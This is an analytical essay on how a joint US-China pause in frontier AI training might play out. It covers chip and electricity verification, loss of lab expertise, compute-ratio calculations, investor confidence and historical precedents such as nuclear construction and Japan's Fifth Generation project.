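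Beijing would probably spend far more on chips, since it wants them anyway. This would also be the most valuable preparation for a restart, because a shortage of good chips is one of the main limits on Chinese labs. A simple cap on training would let China build factories and stockpile chips throughout the pause. To stop that, negotiators would have to limit or track chip production, and China might see a limit as an American attempt to make its export controls permanent. Chip factories are difficult to hide because they are large and use specialised equipment, but finished chips are small, so inspectors would need to follow them from the factory to the data centre.

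Data centres can do other useful work during a pause and train models afterwards, so a government that wanted to be ready to resume training would have a good excuse to build them. Inspectors could check what the chips were running, as the proposals for monitored sites would require. A partner country could also look from outside for electricity use that didn't match the work a site reported. A cluster of 10,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 needs roughly 14 megawatts, which is easy to notice at an isolated site but much harder to detect next to a heavy electricity user such as a steelworks.

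Chinese officials would most naturally choose applications, given the preference for practical uses that Chan described to Congress. These projects would bring labs revenue and give local officials results to report. They would preserve some engineering skills, such as running models cheaply on thousands of chips, but not the experience of training a new frontier model.

Military work would worry a partner in a pause most. China's army could keep paying AI teams for work on drones, intelligence or cyber-attacks, much of which needs no frontier training. But a secret military data centre would be the obvious place for a forbidden training run, and neither China nor the United States is likely to give foreign inspectors free access to one. If an agreement left the military out, each side would have to rely on intelligence agencies and defectors to detect violations.

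A partner in the pause would learn little about any of this from budgets. Government money often passes through several funds before it reaches a company, and a grant for "AI infrastructure" could pay for inference, training or an office block. Inspectors would learn more by tracking chips and electricity.

### Keeping a lab open and keeping it capable

A lab can survive as a company after losing the people and habits that made it good. Much of the skill in training a frontier model comes from doing it. Engineers must notice when one of thousands of chips is quietly making errors, decide whether a strange result comes from the data or the code, and know when to stop a run that has already cost millions of dollars. They write some of this down, but a new team could not learn the job from the notes alone.

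The American organisations that made nuclear warheads, for example, survived the end of the Cold War on government money. But when they needed to make a classified material known as Fogbank again, few records existed and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the nuclear weapons agency had spent $69 million trying to solve the problem.

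That loss took many years, and most AI experts would still be of working age after a two-year pause. AI teams could also practise on models below the legal limit. But AI researchers change jobs more easily than weapons engineers, and teams couldn't practise solving problems that appear only in the largest runs. If the best people left for robotics or finance, Beijing could hire replacements, but money couldn't give them the experience they had missed.

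State funds might not notice if a lab lost the team behind its best model. A city government wants a lab to keep its office, hire local graduates and sell software to nearby hospitals, and the lab could do all of that for years without that team.

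## Who would be stronger when training resumed?

The United States would probably restart with several times as much computing capacity as China. China would catch up only if American companies almost stopped buying AI chips for several years while Chinese factories kept making them. But a long pause would erode both countries' skill at training very large models, however much money they had, because that skill fades without practice.

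### What money can preserve

A lab that wants to resume large training runs needs powered data centres, working chips, an experienced team and a way to raise more money.

Data centres and chips would mostly survive a wave of bankruptcies, but a lab might have to outbid other users to get the chips back. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the leading labs probably use less than half of all AI compute. A pause would shift still more compute to inference. A lab that had let its rentals lapse would then bid for chips against banks and software companies. New chips might also be scarce. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in May that chip production was now limiting AI construction and that new factories take years to build.

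Anthropic's rigid contracts with Google and Amazon would become useful at the end of a pause. They would have drained its cash, but they run into the 2030s, so Anthropic would still have computing capacity reserved when its rivals were looking for some.

A lab that wants to keep its researchers during a pause needs other work for them. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause by a single company that moves its researchers to products and to alignment, the work of making AI reliably do what people intend, instead of firing them. Labs could do the same in a joint pause if its rules allowed alignment research.

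American labs have more income to pay for this. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Dan Wang says in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026) that revenue and plentiful computing help American labs attract engineers from around the world, many of them Chinese. During a pause, the computing would matter less because nobody could use it for frontier training, but the labs' higher salaries would still attract engineers.

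### How much computing would the United States have to lose?

Suppose the United States has R times China's usable computing capacity. During the pause it loses a share L of its capacity, and China's capacity grows by a factor G. When training resumes, the ratio is:

R × (1 − L) / G

The two countries would have equal capacity when training resumed if L = 1 − G/R, where L is the share of its capacity the United States loses, G is China's capacity at the end of the pause divided by its capacity at the start, and R is the ratio of American to Chinese capacity at the start. If the United States starts with five times China's capacity and China's doesn't change, the United States would have to lose 80% of its capacity for the two to be equal. If it lost 50%, it would still have 2.5 times China's capacity.

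Most recent estimates of R are above five. Wang put it at roughly seven in November 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, compares the computing installed in the United States with all the computing available to Chinese firms. Rhodium expects the ratio to peak at seven in 2027 if Washington lets China rent American computing, and to reach twelve that year if Washington strictly enforces its export controls.

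The gap is wider when counting only the chips that companies own. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71%, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, or about 14 times as much as all Chinese companies combined. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China a larger share, around 11%, but it measures electrical power, which overstates what Chinese chips can train because they do less work with the same electricity.

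The table shows how much of its capacity the United States would have to lose for China to draw level.

| Starting ratio | China stands still | China doubles its capacity | China quadruples its capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 7 to 1 | 86% | 71% | 43% |
| 14 to 1 | 93% | 86% | 71% |

A financial crisis could hardly destroy 86% of American capacity. Even if every chip outside China and the five hyperscalers belonged to an American company, and all of them disappeared, the United States would lose only about a quarter of its capacity. In practice, a failed neocloud's chips would go to its lenders or to a buyer.

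### What if China keeps building?

The last column of the table is more worrying for the United States, because a country can quadruple its AI computing capacity in a short time. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country's capacity at the start of a two-year pause would be less than a tenth of what it would otherwise have had by the end. Building new capacity therefore matters much more than losing old chips.

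A rough calculation shows how far American building would have to fall. It rests on these assumptions:

- **Starting point.** China has 1 unit of computing and the United States has 7.
- **American building.** At the usual growth rate, the United States would add about 16 units a year.
- **Chinese building.** China adds about 1.3 units a year. Huawei makes less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia, according to Epoch AI, and it supplied about half of the Chinese-made AI chips sold in China in 2025. Doubling 4% gives 8% of the American figure.
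- **No imports and no losses.** China buys no foreign chips, and every chip in both countries keeps working.

The results are the ratio of American to Chinese capacity when training resumes:

| Length of pause | American purchases fall by half | They fall by 90% | They stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.6 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |
| 2 years | 6.5 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 4 years | 6.4 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

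In a two-year pause, American purchases could fall by about 44% before China narrowed the gap. If they fell by 90% and half of the existing American chips also became unusable, the United States would still be ahead by 1.9 to 1. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, so growth may have slowed a little. Using that rate for both countries would raise the lowest figures in the table.

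The assumption about Chinese building is probably generous to China. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, Feith cited estimates that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips that year and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000, or about 1% to 2% as many. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to be only about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Somala and Bye argue in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) that export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030.

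But Chinese chipmakers aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. If they did so by the second year of a pause, China would end that year with 8.7 units, more than the 7 the United States had when the pause began. American companies would be behind if they had bought no chips during the pause, but would still lead by 2.6 to 1 if they had kept buying at half the usual rate.

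China might also get American chips. If American labs cut their orders, Nvidia would have spare output and more reason to press Washington to let it sell to China. Export policy could easily matter more than financial markets. Without a pause, Rhodium Group's forecasts for 2030 range between 3 to 1 and 17 to 1, depending mostly on how strictly Washington enforces export controls and how well Chinese chip factories do.

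National totals can also mislead, because a single project has to do the training. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which puts the American advantage at five to one, estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing and DeepSeek barely 1%. It argues that China could catch up or even take the lead by concentrating its chips better than the United States does. A pause would give Beijing time to arrange that, though mergers could also concentrate American computing.

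Concentrating chips would be slow because China's big sites are still fairly small. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has capacity equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips. The campus is probably one of the largest in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power.

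### Would a pause bring on an AI winter?

All of this depends on American companies being willing and able to keep buying. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that they would not be. wolajacy predicts that a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a period when money and interest leave the field, as they did in the 1970s and late 1980s.

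The argument assumes that AI improves mainly because companies use more computing. They can use more because chips get cheaper over the long run (Moore's law) and investors put in more money every year. Chips improve slowly and steadily. Investment grows quickly, but it depends on momentum, the cost of debt and market sentiment. wolajacy compares investment to a flywheel that makes progress look exponential. If a pause stopped the flywheel, it would be hard to restart, and only Moore's law would be left. Moore's law traditionally means a doubling about every two years, while AI computing now doubles every seven months.

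wolajacy's main evidence for the fragility of investment is the panic over Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia in November. The same month also supplies a counterexample, because investors who were frightened of AI spending in general still rushed to buy Anthropic's shares.

Revenue is the main difference between the AI industry of 2026 and the one that collapsed in the 1980s. AI companies then sold specialised machines to a small market, which disappeared when cheaper general-purpose computers could do the same work. Anthropic's revenue was running at $67.8 billion a year before its listing. If a pause allowed inference, most of that income could continue, giving investors a reason to reconsider investing in the company when the pause ended.

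The dotcom crash suggests that both sides are partly right. American venture capital investment in start-ups fell from about $105 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003, and the Nasdaq did not pass its 2000 peak until 2015. But Google had no trouble listing its shares in 2004, because it was already profitable. After a pause, investors would probably return within months to labs with healthy sales and much later, if at all, to unproven labs.

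Katja Grace, a researcher who favours stopping dangerous AI, finds the worry about a permanent halt hard to understand. She thinks people who saw great benefits in AI would not forget about it, and in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) she rates the risk that AI would stay stopped for an extremely long time as low. Even if she is right, the United States could still have a serious problem, because a five-year funding shortage would give China five years to build. It is unclear whether China could use that time, since its labs also depend on private investors, who sold along with everyone else in September.

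### Nuclear power: what happens when building stops

American nuclear construction is the best precedent for wolajacy's argument. Utilities in the United States cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, then ordered none for about 30 years. Electricity demand had grown more slowly than they expected, construction costs had risen sharply and interest rates were high. Orders had already stopped before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which made things worse.

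Owners of the existing reactors learned to run them at about 90% of capacity, up from less than 60% around 1980, and the reactors supplied roughly a fifth of the country's electricity. This brought in income but didn't keep construction teams in practice, so when utilities tried to build again, they had to train workers and suppliers almost from scratch. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which started up in 2023 and 2024, were about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The federal government had guaranteed up to $12 billion of the loans. The reactors' designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017, and utilities in South Carolina abandoned a similar pair after spending about $9 billion.

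During a pause, inference would be like the old reactors, in that it could keep a lab profitable for years without preserving its ability to train new models.

State finance kept France building nuclear reactors through the 1980s, when American utilities had stopped, but it didn't keep French builders in practice once the country had enough reactors. In 1974 the government decided on a huge building programme, and the state-owned utility EDF borrowed the money. France eventually got about three quarters of its electricity from 58 reactors. EDF started building the last reactor of that generation in 1991 and didn't start the next one, Flamanville 3, until 2007, though it had a rich and patient owner the whole time. Flamanville 3 was supposed to take about five years and cost €3.3 billion, but it took 17 years and its cost roughly quadrupled.

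China has avoided such a long gap. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, its government stopped approving new reactors for about 19 months but let work continue on those already under construction. The industry recovered easily, and by 2025 China had nearly 60 reactors in operation and about 30 more on the way.

State money helped France and China keep building reactors when private companies might have given up, but it did little to preserve the skill once building stopped. If a pause bound both America and China, labs in both countries would lose practice at training models. The loss would be smaller than in nuclear power, because a training run takes months and a reactor takes many years. AI teams could relearn their trade much faster if they had stayed together.

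### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Fifth Generation computer project is a test of the other half of the argument, that steady government funding produces a lead. The trade ministry launched it in 1982 to build computers that could reason, using many processors at once and programming based on formal logic. Japan spent about 54 billion yen (roughly $400 million) on it over the following decade. Americans took the threat seriously, and the Pentagon started a large AI programme partly in response.

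American AI then went into its second winter. The market for its specialised computers collapsed in 1987, and the Pentagon cut back its support. Japan kept paying until 1992 but gained almost nothing commercially, though it should have come out ahead if patient money wins. The project built working parallel machines, but hardly anyone wanted them. The huge private market for personal computers and workstations had improved ordinary processors so quickly that there was little reason to buy special ones. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software to anyone for free.

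The Japanese officials committed to one technical approach ten years in advance. A Chinese lab that depended on state money during a pause could make the same mistake if researchers elsewhere found a better method. But Chinese labs use much the same methods as American ones, and they sell to real customers.

Japan's record in memory chips is more encouraging for China. Between 1976 and 1980 the same ministry helped fund a joint research programme with the country's big electronics companies, which overtook their American competitors in memory chips in the 1980s. State support worked well when everyone knew what to make and the hard part was making it cheaply and reliably. This is much more true of China's chip factories than of its frontier labs.

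### Short, long and open-ended pauses

A pause of up to a year would probably change little. Some neoclouds might fail, but Anthropic could pay its bills throughout, and most data centres already under construction would open. Researchers could spend the time on safety work and products, and few would forget how to train a large model.

In a pause of two to four years, differences between companies would start to matter more than which country they were in. Companies with profits from other businesses, such as Alphabet and Tencent, could wait, but stand-alone labs in both countries might need new money or a rescuer. American chip purchases would probably fall by much less than 90% if inference kept growing, so the United States would keep most of its advantage in computing. Losing practice at training models would be more serious than in a short pause, but it would affect labs in both countries.

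An open-ended pause is the most dangerous kind for American finance, because investors can price a two-year delay but not one that might last forever. They would value a lab on its existing products, and many would decline to pay for chips meant mainly for a training run that governments might never allow. China's government would still want chips for its own reasons, so this is the case in which American purchases could collapse while Chinese factories kept expanding.

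*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides past moratoriums on technology into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became permanent bans. The first group includes the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research (splicing genes from different organisms) in 1974 and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. The 1974 halt did no lasting harm to investment. Genentech, the first big company to use the technique, opened in 1976. But the example is only mildly reassuring, because hardly any biotechnology companies existed in 1974 for the halt to bankrupt. The 2014 moratorium lasted more than three years, which would be a long time for an AI lab to keep paying for computing.

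Many of the strongest supporters of a pause want a long one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants AI research and development to stop as soon as possible, before negotiations with China, and to resume slowly if those negotiations fail. An investor would see this plan as a pause of unknown length that might start out one-sided.

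### Which terms would narrow the gap?

A stated end date would help American companies most, because they have far larger computing contracts to pay for while they wait. It would reassure their lenders and let labs promise their staff something to come back to. But the date would have to be credible, and there are good reasons to doubt it would be. In a comment on *Financial Costs of an AI Pause*, McCluskey wrote that he did not expect two years to be enough to solve the alignment problem. He also expected the resumption to be a messy compromise between several goals, some related to job losses. If the danger remained on the agreed date, governments would face strong pressure to extend the pause.

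Investors would also want to know how fast development could go after the pause. In McCluskey's model, that speed matters more than the pause's length. Supporters of a pause may reasonably object to a fixed end date, since the pause is meant to last until training is safe. Published conditions for restarting, with regular scheduled reviews, would give investors less certainty than a fixed date but much more than no date.

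Permission to run inference during a pause would be worth more money to American labs than to Chinese ones, because a ban would cost OpenAI and Anthropic about ten times as much revenue as China's six leading firms. A ban would also leave the hyperscalers with no use for most of their AI chips, so new orders would probably stop. In the calculation above, China comes closest to drawing level when inference is banned, at 1.1 to 1 after four years. The permission would also need to cover small improvements to existing products, or customers might gradually lose interest.

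Limits on building would stop China from turning steady government funding into a larger share of the world's computing. They would protect America's relative position even as they hurt American chipmakers and neoclouds, which depend on new construction. The form of the limit would be hard to negotiate. If each side could expand by the same percentage, the ratio would stay at 7 to 1, and Beijing would have little reason to agree to remain that far behind. If each side could add the same amount, say as much each year as China has now, the ratio would fall to 3 to 1 after two years, which Washington would have trouble defending.
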